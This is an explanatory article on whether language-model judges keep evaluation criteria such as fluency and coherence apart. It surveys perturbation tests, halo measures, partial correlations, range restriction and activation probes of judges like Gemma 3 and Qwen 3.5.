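- telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion
- having it list the relevant errors before scoring
- having it check its own evaluation for material about other criteria, then revise it
- including the definitions of the other criteria in the prompt.

Direct instructions produced slight and unstable gains, and none of the methods worked well across the board.

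### Do newer judges still do this?

Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on judges from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still cite the original as evidence about model judges in general. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, uses it to question the judges' discriminant validity, meaning whether scores meant to measure different things actually differ. But GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are several generations old, so the exact drops shouldn't be applied to current models.

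Some of the same researchers ran more perturbation tests a year later. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on damaged titles and summaries in seven languages. For most models, scores fell furthest when the damaged text was in English. The study measured only how far scores fell when they should have, so it can't show whether scores that should have stayed the same also fell.

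The best evidence about newer models comes from texts that were not deliberately damaged. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, used texts that people had already scored on several criteria. For each criterion, they split the texts into two groups, one where the human score was close to the scores for the other criteria and one where it was far from them. A judge that relies on overall quality will do well on the first group, where overall quality is a good guide to the score on that criterion. It will do badly on the second, which would include a coherent chat full of spelling mistakes. The researchers therefore compared how well the judge's scores correlated with the human scores in each group.

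Every model the researchers tested had a significant gap on at least some criteria. For GPT-5.4 mini, the correlation on SummEval was on average 0.20 lower in the second group, and the gap was significant for all four criteria. On chatbot replies, the gap averaged 0.09 and was significant for only one of the four criteria. The researchers also explicitly instructed three models not to let other criteria influence the score, which made almost no difference on average, much as in the 2024 experiment.

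Interpreting the gap this way assumes that the human scores are right. If people had rated the second group less reliably, any judge's scores for that group would have correlated less with theirs. This is less likely because the human annotators agreed about equally in both groups, although they could also have agreed because they shared a bias. The researchers didn't control what was wrong with each text, so the gap shows that something irrelevant to a criterion affected its score, but not whether that was bad grammar.

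In other recent experiments, judges gave each damaged text only one score. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, tested Themis and a newer version of Prometheus, two small models trained as judges, on news summaries. Themis typically gave 4 out of 5 to a summary with wrong tenses but 2 to one with the wrong names. GPT-3.5's overall score also fell much further for a conflicting fact than for wrong verbs. However, Vasava and Jiang kept only summaries whose rating had changed, so their results don't show how often damage left a rating unchanged.

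Models that reason at length before answering may be more sensitive to structure. *What is Good?* (2026) tested two such models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, on damaged literary passages. Damage to the structure lowered scores by 2.78 points with DeepSeek R1 and 3.20 with QwQ, while damage to the vocabulary lowered them by about 0.4 with each. GPT-3.5, by contrast, reacted more to spelling errors than to changes in sentence order. But the kinds of damage were different, a novelist's structure matters more than the order of three sentences in a summary, and the QwQ figures come from a single run.

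### Damaged conversations

Researchers were damaging dialogues to study coherence well before they used language models as judges. *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels* (2019) made conversations incoherent by shuffling the turns or replacing one with a line from another conversation, then used them to train and test models that scored coherence. Shuffled turns should be a stronger test than shuffled summaries, since an answer that comes before its question is easy to notice. But these models scored only coherence, so the results can't show whether the same damage would also have lowered a grammar score.

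*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested how often general-purpose models detected damage to chatbot replies. A contradiction should have lowered the score for relevance, and an unnatural paraphrase should have lowered the score for how understandable the reply was. ChatGPT detected 45% of the unnatural paraphrases but only 10% of the contradictions. Google's PaLM 2 detected 31% of the paraphrases and 53% of the contradictions, so not every model was more sensitive to wording than to logic. The published rates cover only the scores that should have fallen, so they don't show whether the models lowered other scores too.

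*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) gives a small example of leakage in ordinary chatbot dialogues. One dialogue was fluent but contained a made-up statement that made it harder to understand. All but one of the evaluation methods labelled it as not fluent. The exception scored fluency from 0 to 100 and gave this dialogue a much lower score than the others, though still above the pass mark. A yes-or-no scale can therefore hide or exaggerate leakage, depending on which side of the pass mark the score falls. The judges were also poor at detecting incoherent replies, and the best of them reached a correlation of only 0.27 with human labels.

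The benchmark *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can identify a flaw, instead of having them score it. It uses generated pairs of conversations in which one conversation has a single flaw in a single turn. The seven types of flaw include contradicting an earlier answer, burying the main point in a disorganized reply and forgetting an instruction the user gave at the start. A judge gets credit only if it correctly names the worse conversation, the turn and the type of flaw. Of the 21 models tested, the weaker ones tended to put most flaws into one category, so some judges have trouble distinguishing even between discourse-level flaws. But none of the seven types is bad grammar, so a judge could rank first and still take a point off Marta's chat for coherence because she wrote "gived".

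## If scores on different criteria rise and fall together, is the judge at fault?

Perturbation tests need deliberately damaged texts. Most evaluations produce only a table of scores, so researchers have to look there for signs that the judge mixed up the criteria. Suppose a model judge scores 200 support chats from several generators, and its fluency and coherence scores correlate at 0.76. This correlation has three possible explanations.

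Scores on two criteria may rise and fall together for any or all of three reasons: the texts really are good or bad on both, the judge's overall impression of a text influences both scores (a halo effect), or the rubric's definitions overlap.

Researchers can separate the possible causes of the correlation by changing one part of the evaluation at a time. If the texts are the cause, the correlation should remain when one judge scores fluency and another scores coherence. If the cause is a halo effect, where a judge's overall impression of a text influences every score, the correlation should mostly disappear, unless both judges formed the same impression. If the cause is overlapping definitions, the correlation would remain with separate judges, but rewriting the definitions to remove the overlap should lower it, even with the same texts and judges.

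### Comparing judges as well as criteria

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the term "discriminant validity" in 1959, along with a method for testing it. Rönkkö and Cho (2022) explain in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* that the method requires at least two ways of measuring each quality. Here, a person and a model could both score the same chats. The correlations below are invented.

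| | Person's coherence | Model's fluency | Model's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's fluency | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Person's coherence | | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Model's fluency | | | 0.76 |

The two judges' scores for the same criterion correlate more strongly (0.60 and 0.55) than their scores for different criteria (0.30), as they should. They should also correlate more strongly than one judge's scores for different criteria. The person passes this test, since the person's scores for different criteria correlate at 0.45, but the model fails it, because its fluency scores correlate more strongly with its own coherence scores than with the person's fluency scores. With more criteria, Campbell and Fiske would also check that the criteria relate to one another in a similar pattern for both judges.

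The drop from 0.76 to 0.30 when the scores come from different judges suggests that much of the 0.76 depends on using one judge for both. The drop isn't all due to halo, though. Correlations between the two judges will also fall if the person and the model understand "coherence" differently, or if either scores carelessly.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that the criteria are separate either, since two judges can make the same mistake. If a person and a model both reward polished sentences when they should be scoring coherence, they will agree. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues found that models that used only the surface form of texts could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

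*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the method to six personality traits of simulated users, with a model judge scoring the open-ended answers. In 360 tests, measurements of the same trait correlated significantly 99% of the time. Their correlation was higher than those between different traits measured in different ways 79% of the time, and higher than those between different traits measured in the same way 71% of the time. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often failed. Imaginative people may well tend to be curious, whereas a general halo effect in the judge should have affected all six traits.

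Random error complicates these comparisons because it lowers every correlation. Rönkkö and Cho therefore define discriminant validity by the correlation that remains after correcting for measurement error. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. A score's reliability is roughly how well it correlates with a repeat of itself. If fluency and coherence correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the corrected value is 0.60 / √(0.7 × 0.6), or 0.93. The criteria looked moderately distinct only because of random error in the scores. But the correction doesn't remove halo, which isn't random, since a judge who dislikes Marta's English will probably dislike it again on a second reading.

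Random errors in the scores can even make a halo look negative. Suppose two qualities truly correlate at 0.5, a halo raises the correlation between their scores to 0.7, and random errors then reduce it to 0.42. A researcher who knew the true correlation would wrongly conclude that the judge had exaggerated the differences between the qualities. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people overestimated the correlations between qualities only when the true correlations were small. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalyses those data and supports the explanation that inaccurate ratings can hide a real halo.

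### Five criteria that gave nearly the same ranking

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied model judges on a much larger scale in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a chatbot's answers to 500 difficult questions with a baseline model's. Four judges compared each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Each time, they chose one of five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

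Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 when averaged over the four judges. The researchers call this "factor collapse" and conclude that the judges couldn't meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

But the chatbots differed enormously, from versions of GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a 2022 model with only 125 million parameters. OPT-125M would probably give answers that were wrong, incomplete and badly written, so even a perfect judge's scores for those three criteria would have been highly correlated. The study had no human scores on the five criteria to show how high the correlations should have been.

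The rubric also linked some of the criteria. Under the rubric, short answers "typically score higher" on both correctness and conciseness, and answers were supposed to lose correctness points for typos or for ignoring style instructions. Judges also had to avoid mixing the criteria, which is hard under those definitions.

Asking for all the scores in one reply doesn't seem to be the main reason they rise and fall together. When the researchers had judges score correctness, conciseness or style alone, the scores changed a lot but the chatbots' ranking stayed largely the same. This could mean the judges formed the same general impression each time, or that the better chatbots really were better in most respects.

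Rönkkö and Cho's definition leaves room for judgement about how high a correlation is too high. A correlation of 0.93 can matter even if the judge is not at fault, because it means that one criterion's scores account for about 86% (0.93 squared) of the variation in the other's. The second score therefore adds little to the ranking of those particular chatbots. It might still be useful for a different set, such as chatbots that all write well but differ in how often they get facts wrong.

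### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their own scores, which they call schematic adherence. They fitted this equation to each judge's verdicts:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The b's are weights chosen to make the errors as small as possible. A second equation added the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, in case the judge combined criteria in a more complicated way. R² is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that an equation explains, and schematic adherence is the larger of the two equations' R² values. The table shows what the better equation left unexplained.

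| Judge | Unexplained variation in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Unexplained variation isn't always a fault, because the prompt told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. Suppose a judge assesses maths questions only on correctness and poems only on style, with equal numbers of each. If correctness and style are unrelated, a single equation for both kinds of question explains only half the variation, even though the judge followed its own criteria perfectly.

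However, changing weights matter much less if the criteria nearly always agree. In the same example, if correctness and style were correlated at 0.93, the equation would leave only 3.5% unexplained. So if the DeepSeek judge's criterion scores were that similar on individual answers, its 90% is hard to attribute to sensible weighting. Failed attempts to extract a score, which the researchers recorded as "no preference", may have contributed. They affected about 13% to 17% of the DeepSeek judge's scores in the relevant runs, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o mini.

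The DeepSeek judge also fits the halo explanation poorly. If one general impression had determined all its scores, it should have determined the overall verdict too, and the scores would have predicted that verdict well. They didn't, so the judge seems inconsistent, which is a different fault from halo. GPT-4o mini's results fit a halo better, but they also fit a judge that weighs five separate criteria sensibly.

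Averaging may explain why the criteria correlated so strongly even though single verdicts were so erratic. Random errors cancel out over 500 questions, so a judge can be inconsistent on each question and still rank the chatbots in nearly the same order on every criterion. When the researchers converted the verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ratings hide the judges' uncertainty, which matters more to someone using a single verdict than to someone who only wants to rank chatbots.

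The researchers' other measure, psychometric validity, combines three statistics for each criterion:

- Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the judge's scores for that criterion rank the chatbots from question to question. A value of 0.70 or less earns 0 and 0.95 or more earns 1.
- The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores. It divides the criterion's link to its own hidden variable by its strongest link to any other. A ratio of 1 or less earns 0 and 2 or more earns 1.
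- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within the same criterion. A value of 0 earns 1 and 0.85 or more earns 0.

The benchmark combines the cross-loading and HTMT scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. It then averages the result with the alpha score and reduces it by the share of missing scores. For example, a criterion with an alpha of 0.90, a cross-loading ratio of 1.5 and an HTMT of 0.51 would get scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The harmonic mean of 0.5 and 0.4 is 0.44, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.62. If 10% of the scores were missing, the final value would be 0.56. The benchmark's score is the average over the five criteria.

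Half of this measure increases with consistency, which a halo effect can raise. A judge who always favours the same chatbots will have a high alpha on every criterion. Zhu (2026) makes a similar point in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*: a judge with a higher alpha isn't necessarily more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

### Measuring halo in essay scores

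A more direct approach is to estimate how good each text is, then check whether a judge departs from that estimate in the same direction on every criterion. Sunkavalli (2026) did this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered study whose hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed before the main data collection. Twelve model judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They scored each essay three times, from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies.

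A statistical model estimated the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each competency. It predicted every score from these estimates, with a small adjustment for each repetition. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. Suppose the model predicts 120 for two competencies on each of two essays. A judge who gives the first essay 160 on both competencies and the second essay 80 on both has residuals of +40 on both for the first and −40 on both for the second. The residuals for the two competencies rise and fall together, which suggests halo. If the judge gave 160 and 80 to the first essay and 80 and 160 to the second, the residuals would move in opposite directions.

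Sunkavalli standardised the residuals and averaged their correlations over all pairs of competencies. This "residual halo" averaged 0.264 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The judges' original scores were much more strongly correlated, at 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of that to real differences in students' ability rather than to halo.

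Sunkavalli compared the model judges' residual halo of 0.264 with that of trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The raters' residual halo was 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, averaging 0.148. The model judges exceeded that average by slightly more than the 0.10 margin set in advance, so they appeared to have more halo than people.

But the two groups had scored different essays in different languages. Sunkavalli then had model judges score the English essays and analysed their scores together with the human ones. The result reversed:

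| English essays | Model judges | Two human raters, analysed with the models | Human raters, analysed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Second set | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.26 |

The human raters' scores had not changed, only the calibration, meaning the set of judges whose scores the statistical model used to estimate quality. A likely reason is that, with human raters alone, their shared impression of an essay became part of its estimated quality and disappeared from the residuals. When the model judges were included, their scores largely determined the estimate, so a human rater who liked an essay more than the model judges did had higher residuals on every criterion, even if that rater was right.

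Residual halo therefore includes some disagreement with the other judges about the text as a whole. It can also miss a halo that all the judges share, since that would be counted as part of the essay's estimated quality. Sunkavalli concludes that values can't be compared between studies with different calibrations or scoring schemes. A judge with a halo of 0.20 in one paper may be no better than one with 0.40 in another. Sunkavalli also concludes that it is still unresolved whether models have more halo than trained people.

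Research on human raters supports this. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition of halo. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, tested whether people who showed more halo in one set of ratings also showed more in another. When the behaviour they rated changed, the correlation between their halo in the two sets was only about 0.20. Halo seems to depend partly on the situation, so we can't tell from one measurement how much halo a judge will show elsewhere.

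Sunkavalli's best evidence that the judges caused some of the correlation came from having six of the cheaper models score 125 essays again, with a separate prompt for each competency. The models' median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so the students' abilities can't explain the drop.

### Can researchers subtract overall quality?

In many evaluations, a single judge gives an overall score and a score for each criterion. A tempting solution is to use the overall score to remove whatever fluency and coherence have in common, by calculating a partial correlation. *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses* (2020), a paper on physics tests, explains this statistic in terms of residuals. A researcher predicts each chat's fluency score from its overall score, does the same for coherence, and correlates the residuals, which are the differences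 between the actual and predicted scores.

With F for fluency, C for coherence and Q for overall quality, the formula is:

partial r = (r_FC − r_FQ × r_CQ) / √((1 − r_FQ²) × (1 − r_CQ²))

Suppose fluency and coherence correlate at 0.76, and each correlates at 0.85 with overall quality. Their partial correlation, controlling for overall quality, is (0.76 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.14. So among chats with the same overall score, fluency and coherence are almost unrelated.

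The judge's overall score contains its general impression of the chats, including any halo. The calculation therefore removes real quality and halo together, so it can't show which one produced the 0.76, and it doesn't establish that the judge separates the criteria well.

The result is also sensitive to how strongly each criterion correlates with overall quality. The partial correlation would be 0.33 if both correlations were 0.80, but −0.26 if both were 0.90. A modest change in how the judge forms its overall score can thus change the apparent relationship between fluency and coherence from positive to negative.

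Partial correlations can be negative even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose fluency and coherence are unrelated, and the overall score is their average. Among chats with an overall score of 3, one that scores 5 for fluency must score 1 for coherence, and one that scores 4 must score 2. The partial correlation between fluency and coherence, controlling for the overall score, is therefore −1. With five unrelated criteria that count equally, it would be −0.25 for every pair. Statisticians call this collider bias, where two unrelated things can look related once a researcher controls for something that depends on both.

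Psychologists argued over the same problem in the 1980s, after Landy and colleagues proposed using partial correlation to remove halo from ratings of employees. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) objects that the method treats particular skills as unrelated to overall performance, and that it inevitably removes some real differences between employees. Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) defended the method in *Statistical control of halo*, but *Control of Halo Error* (1985) repeats the concern about losing real differences and proposes a different regression method.

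In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, for example, Uehara (2026) analysed recent role-play conversations by 130 learners of English. About 80 trained raters had scored each learner on ten criteria and given an overall score. Uehara compared these scores with an automatic measure based mainly on speech timing, such as how often the learner paused and how many words came between pauses.

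| Criterion | Correlation with the timing measure | After controlling for overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.765 | +0.44 |
| Accuracy | 0.744 | +0.27 |
| Logicality | 0.686 | −0.17 |
| Purposefulness | 0.684 | −0.21 |
| Sophistication | 0.682 | −0.30 |

Uehara takes the last column as strong evidence that the timing measure reflects delivery and not general proficiency. The order of the criteria supports that, but the negative signs don't mean that learners who speak smoothly are less logical, since the original correlation with logicality was 0.686. The overall score probably reflects both delivery and content, so if two learners have the same overall score and one speaks more smoothly, the other probably had better content.

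High correlations with the overall score exaggerate the effect. Suppose the overall score correlated at 0.75 with the timing measure and 0.96 with sophistication. It would then account for a correlation of 0.72 between the two. The original correlation of 0.682 is only 0.04 lower, but the partial correlation would be about −0.2. The same arithmetic applies to a judge's scores for two criteria, although the study doesn't test for halo because the timing measure doesn't come from a judge.

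Controlling for a different judge's overall score avoids removing the first judge's halo along with the quality of the texts, but it can fail to remove all of that quality. If the second judge's overall score correlated at only 0.5 with each of the first judge's criteria, the partial correlation in the example would be 0.68. That could reflect both halo and real quality that the second judge missed.

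### How the choice of texts changes the correlation

The correlation between two criteria also depends on how much the texts vary. It usually falls when the range is narrow, which statisticians call range restriction. In an example from *Restricted Range*, a statistics tutorial, grip strength correlated at 0.63 with another measure among 147 workers, but at only 0.47 among the 73 with the strongest grip. Lane notes in *Restriction of Range Demo* that keeping only the highest and lowest values instead makes the correlation higher than in the full group.

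To see why, suppose each chat's fluency and coherence scores consist of a shared part and a part specific to each criterion. If the parts are unrelated and the two specific parts vary equally, then:

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + specific variance)

If scores on two criteria have a shared variance of 4 and each has a specific variance of 1, their correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. If the developer drops the weaker generators and the shared variance falls to 1, the correlation falls to 1/2, or 0.50, even though the judge hasn't improved. The shared variance could come from real differences in quality or from a halo effect, so a low correlation among uniformly good chats doesn't prove that the judge can tell the criteria apart.

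In two studies of automatic metrics for summaries, scores agreed less when the summaries or systems being compared were close in quality. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) reports that metrics agreed less with each other when they ranked only summaries of similar quality, whether poor, average or good. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that the correlations between metrics and human scores were nearly perfect for systems whose scores were far apart, but low or even negative for systems whose scores were close.

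Selecting texts by overall score can create a negative correlation between criteria. Imagine 25 chats, one for each combination of fluency and coherence scores from 1 to 5, so that the two criteria are unrelated. A developer keeps only the chats whose two scores add up to at least 8. Six remain, with scores of 3 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 3, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 5 and 5. The correlation among them is −0.5. Anyone who saw only these six might think that more fluent chats tend to be less coherent.

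Zhu showed that the choice of texts can strongly affect KR-20, a statistic that seems to describe the judge. KR-20 is a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, and it is higher when the scores on a checklist's items rise and fall together. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu also suggests calculating any such statistic on the correct scores for the same texts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 short science answers, its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223. The correct verdicts, which Zhu knew because the answers were written to specification, had a KR-20 of 0.5231. A perfect judge would therefore have produced almost the same low value, which might otherwise have been blamed on the judge.

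The same check would help with the correlation of 0.76 between fluency and coherence. If trusted human scores for the same chats also correlate at 0.76, the model's correlation is no reason to suspect halo. A human correlation of 0.40 would be a reason to examine the model's scores more closely. Unlike Zhu's checklists, though, fluency and coherence have no correct scores that a researcher can build in, and halo may affect the human scores too.

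## Do model judges keep the criteria apart internally?

All the tests so far rely on the scores that judges report. If a judge gives Marta's chat 3 out of 5 for coherence, the score doesn't show whether the judge missed a fault, found one and thought it minor, or found none and used the scale harshly. Researchers can ask a human judge to explain, and with a model whose weights are public, they can also examine the calculations that produce the score.

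Those calculations may contain a judgement that the score does not convey. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to rate how similar two sentences were. Both described a boy jumping into a lake. The model gave them 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on the same pair. The researchers attribute such inconsistencies mainly to the model's last layers, which turn a judgement into an answer in the requested format.

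### Activations, sparse autoencoders and probes

A language model processes text in dozens of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. When a prompt ends by asking for a score, the last layer's activations determine how likely the model is to answer "1", "2" and so on.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the list of activations into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero for any given text. Researchers call each entry a feature, and say that it fires when it isn't zero. Some features fire on one recognisable thing, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

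A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something, such as the experts' coherence scores, from activations or features. If it predicts those scores well for texts that weren't in its training data, the activations must contain information about coherence, whatever score the judge gave.

Haldar and colleagues applied these tools to two judges with about 27 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The judges scored the 1,600 SummEval summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The fluency prompt left out the source article, so a conflict with the source couldn't lower that score. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the score. Their main results come from layer 53, near the end of both models.

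### Choosing the features that track a criterion

The researchers used 1,280 summaries to search for features and kept the other 320 for testing. For each criterion, they divided the 1,280 into high-scoring summaries, with a median expert score of 4 or 5, and low-scoring ones. They called a feature selective if it passed two tests.

The first test measures how unevenly the feature fires. If p is the share of its firings that fall on high-scoring summaries, and p₀ is the share of all summaries that are high-scoring, the effect size is:

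h = 2 × (arcsin √p − arcsin √p₀)

The feature passes the first test if h is above 0.2 or below −0.2. It passes the second, Fisher's exact test, if a feature unrelated to quality would fire at least this unevenly less than 5% of the time.

For coherence, 48.6% of the summaries were high-scoring. A feature that fired on 100 summaries, 60 of them high-scoring, would have an h of 0.23 and pass both tests. A feature that fired on only four summaries, all high-scoring, would have an h of 1.6 but fail the second test, because all four could easily be high-scoring by chance.

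The number of selective features per criterion ranged from 42 (fluency) to 87 (consistency) in Gemma, and from 44 (relevance) to 75 (consistency) in Qwen. When the researchers shuffled the expert scores among the summaries and searched again, they found an average of about 2 to 6 per criterion, so most of the original features weren't due to chance.

But a feature that tracks coherence scores doesn't necessarily detect coherence. Of Gemma's 140 distinct selective features, 113 have automatically written descriptions, and the largest groups concern numbers and code. Haldar and colleagues point out that number features are expected just before a model reports a score.

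### Do different criteria select different features?

Even if a judge treated two criteria identically, the features selected for each could differ by chance. Haldar and colleagues therefore split the 1,280 summaries into random halves and selected features separately in each half. They measured overlap as the share of the smaller set that also appeared in the other. If 40 features were selected in one half, 50 in the other and 34 in both, the overlap would be 34/40, or 0.85.

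| Sets compared | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same criterion, different halves | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Different criteria, different halves | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Random sets, matched in size to the different-criteria sets | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Changing the criterion therefore changed the features much more than changing the sample did. The criteria still shared more features than chance would produce, especially in Gemma.

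Haldar and colleagues conclude that the judges represent the criteria separately, but both the prompt and the expert scores used to select features changed between criteria. Suppose a judge's activations were the same whether it was scoring coherence or fluency. They could still contain information about both, because a model that reads a text may represent its grammar and its content whatever the prompt. The experts' coherence and fluency scores would then select different features, even though the judge's activations did not differ between the criteria. A stricter test would change only the prompt.

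Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, while developing a metric that compares generated texts with human ones. They asked Qwen 3.5 27B to sum up a passage in one word, considering either its coherence or its grammar. They then measured how far nine kinds of damage to the text shifted the model's activations, compared with harmless paraphrasing.

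With the coherence prompt, the activations responded strongly to contradictions, reversed causes, broken transitions and changes of topic. With the grammar prompt, they responded much more weakly to these faults. The response to damage such as shuffled words, repeated sentences and sentences from other documents was about as strong with either prompt. The model and the passages were the same, so the difference must have come from the criterion named in the prompt.

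This is better evidence that the prompt affects what the model represents, but it doesn't show that the model ignores grammar when considering coherence. None of the nine kinds of damage was a simple grammar mistake such as "gived". The closest was shuffling words. Under the coherence prompt, this produced about twice as large a response as shuffling sentences, which may be reasonable, since shuffling words also destroys the meaning. The model wasn't giving scores in this test, so the results don't show whether the distinction would appear in its scores.

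### The fluency scores

Haldar and colleagues next trained a probe on each criterion's selective features, using the expert scores for the 1,280 summaries. The table shows how well the judges' own scores and the probes' predictions agreed with the experts on the 320 test summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma's probe | Qwen's score | Qwen's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
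| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight comparisons, with by far the largest gain on fluency. The negative alphas arose mainly because the judges usually gave lower scores than the experts, who gave most summaries a 5. Across all 1,600 summaries, the judges' fluency scores before rounding still had a weak positive rank correlation with the experts' scores (Kendall's tau of 0.251 for Gemma and 0.299 for Qwen).

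The rubric may have caused much of this. SummEval's definition of fluency rules out formatting problems and capitalisation errors, but its summaries are entirely in lowercase and often have stray spaces, as in "his team 's 0-0 draw with burnley". Haldar and colleagues also added a description of each score, under which a summary with formatting problems in several sentences gets a 2. A judge who followed the rubric literally could therefore mark down nearly every summary, which the experts evidently didn't do.

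The probes had an advantage because they learned the experts' scale from 1,280 examples, while the judges had none. For a fairer comparison, Haldar and colleagues trained another formula on the same examples, using only the probabilities that the judge gave to the scores from 1 to 5. This raised agreement on fluency to 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen, closing about 80% and 70% of the gap with the probes. Most of the gap therefore came from how the judges used the scale. The probes' remaining lead of about 0.2 suggests that the activations contained some information about fluency that the score probabilities did not.

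Coherence gives a cleaner comparison because the judges' scores were less obviously at the wrong level. Retraining on the score probabilities barely helped Gemma (0.511) and made Qwen worse (0.521), while both probes reached 0.68. Learning the experts' scale can't explain the probes' lead.

A probe can also succeed by detecting a property that only correlates with the one it is meant to measure. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and Jameson, 2026) found features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad, but the features mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones.

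Haldar and colleagues checked for simple shortcuts of this kind by training a probe on 13 surface properties, including length, punctuation and capital letters. Its agreement with the experts was highest on coherence, at 0.138, and slightly negative on fluency. The activation probes must therefore have used something more than these properties. But surface properties could still affect the rubric's scores. For example, if every summary is in lowercase, the missing capitals could lower all the scores without affecting which summaries score higher.

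Other studies give mixed evidence on whether probes beat scores:

- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained probes on small models to grade answers to maths and science questions on five criteria, including fluency and logicality. The probes did far better than the models' own scores. But they learned from scores by another model, DeepSeek-V3, so if its impression of the logic affected its fluency scores, the probes would have learned to do the same.
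- Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one looked better. The judges chose correctly 45.6% of the time and the probes 84.6%. On two Indian benchmarks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes had no advantage. The correlations with human scores were close to zero with or without a probe, so there may have been little information to recover.

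### The judges group the criteria differently from the experts

The judges' scores for different criteria were about as distinct as the experts' and far more distinct than the crowd workers'. The average alpha between criteria was 0.10 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen, 0.05 for the experts and 0.45 for the crowd workers.

But the judges didn't share the experts' grouping, which paired coherence with relevance and fluency with consistency. Gemma's closest pair was coherence and fluency (alpha 0.53), while its alpha for consistency and fluency was −0.42. Qwen's consistency scores didn't agree much with its scores on the other three criteria, which were weakly related to each other, with alphas of 0.23 to 0.28.

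Gemma's 0.53 looks like the confusion between grammar and coherence seen in perturbation tests of older judges, but it could also be a side effect of the lowercase text. Gemma scored consistency high and fluency much lower. If the formatting lowered its fluency scores, they would have moved away from its consistency scores and perhaps closer to its coherence scores. Because alpha depends on the level of the scores, this could make fluency and coherence look related.

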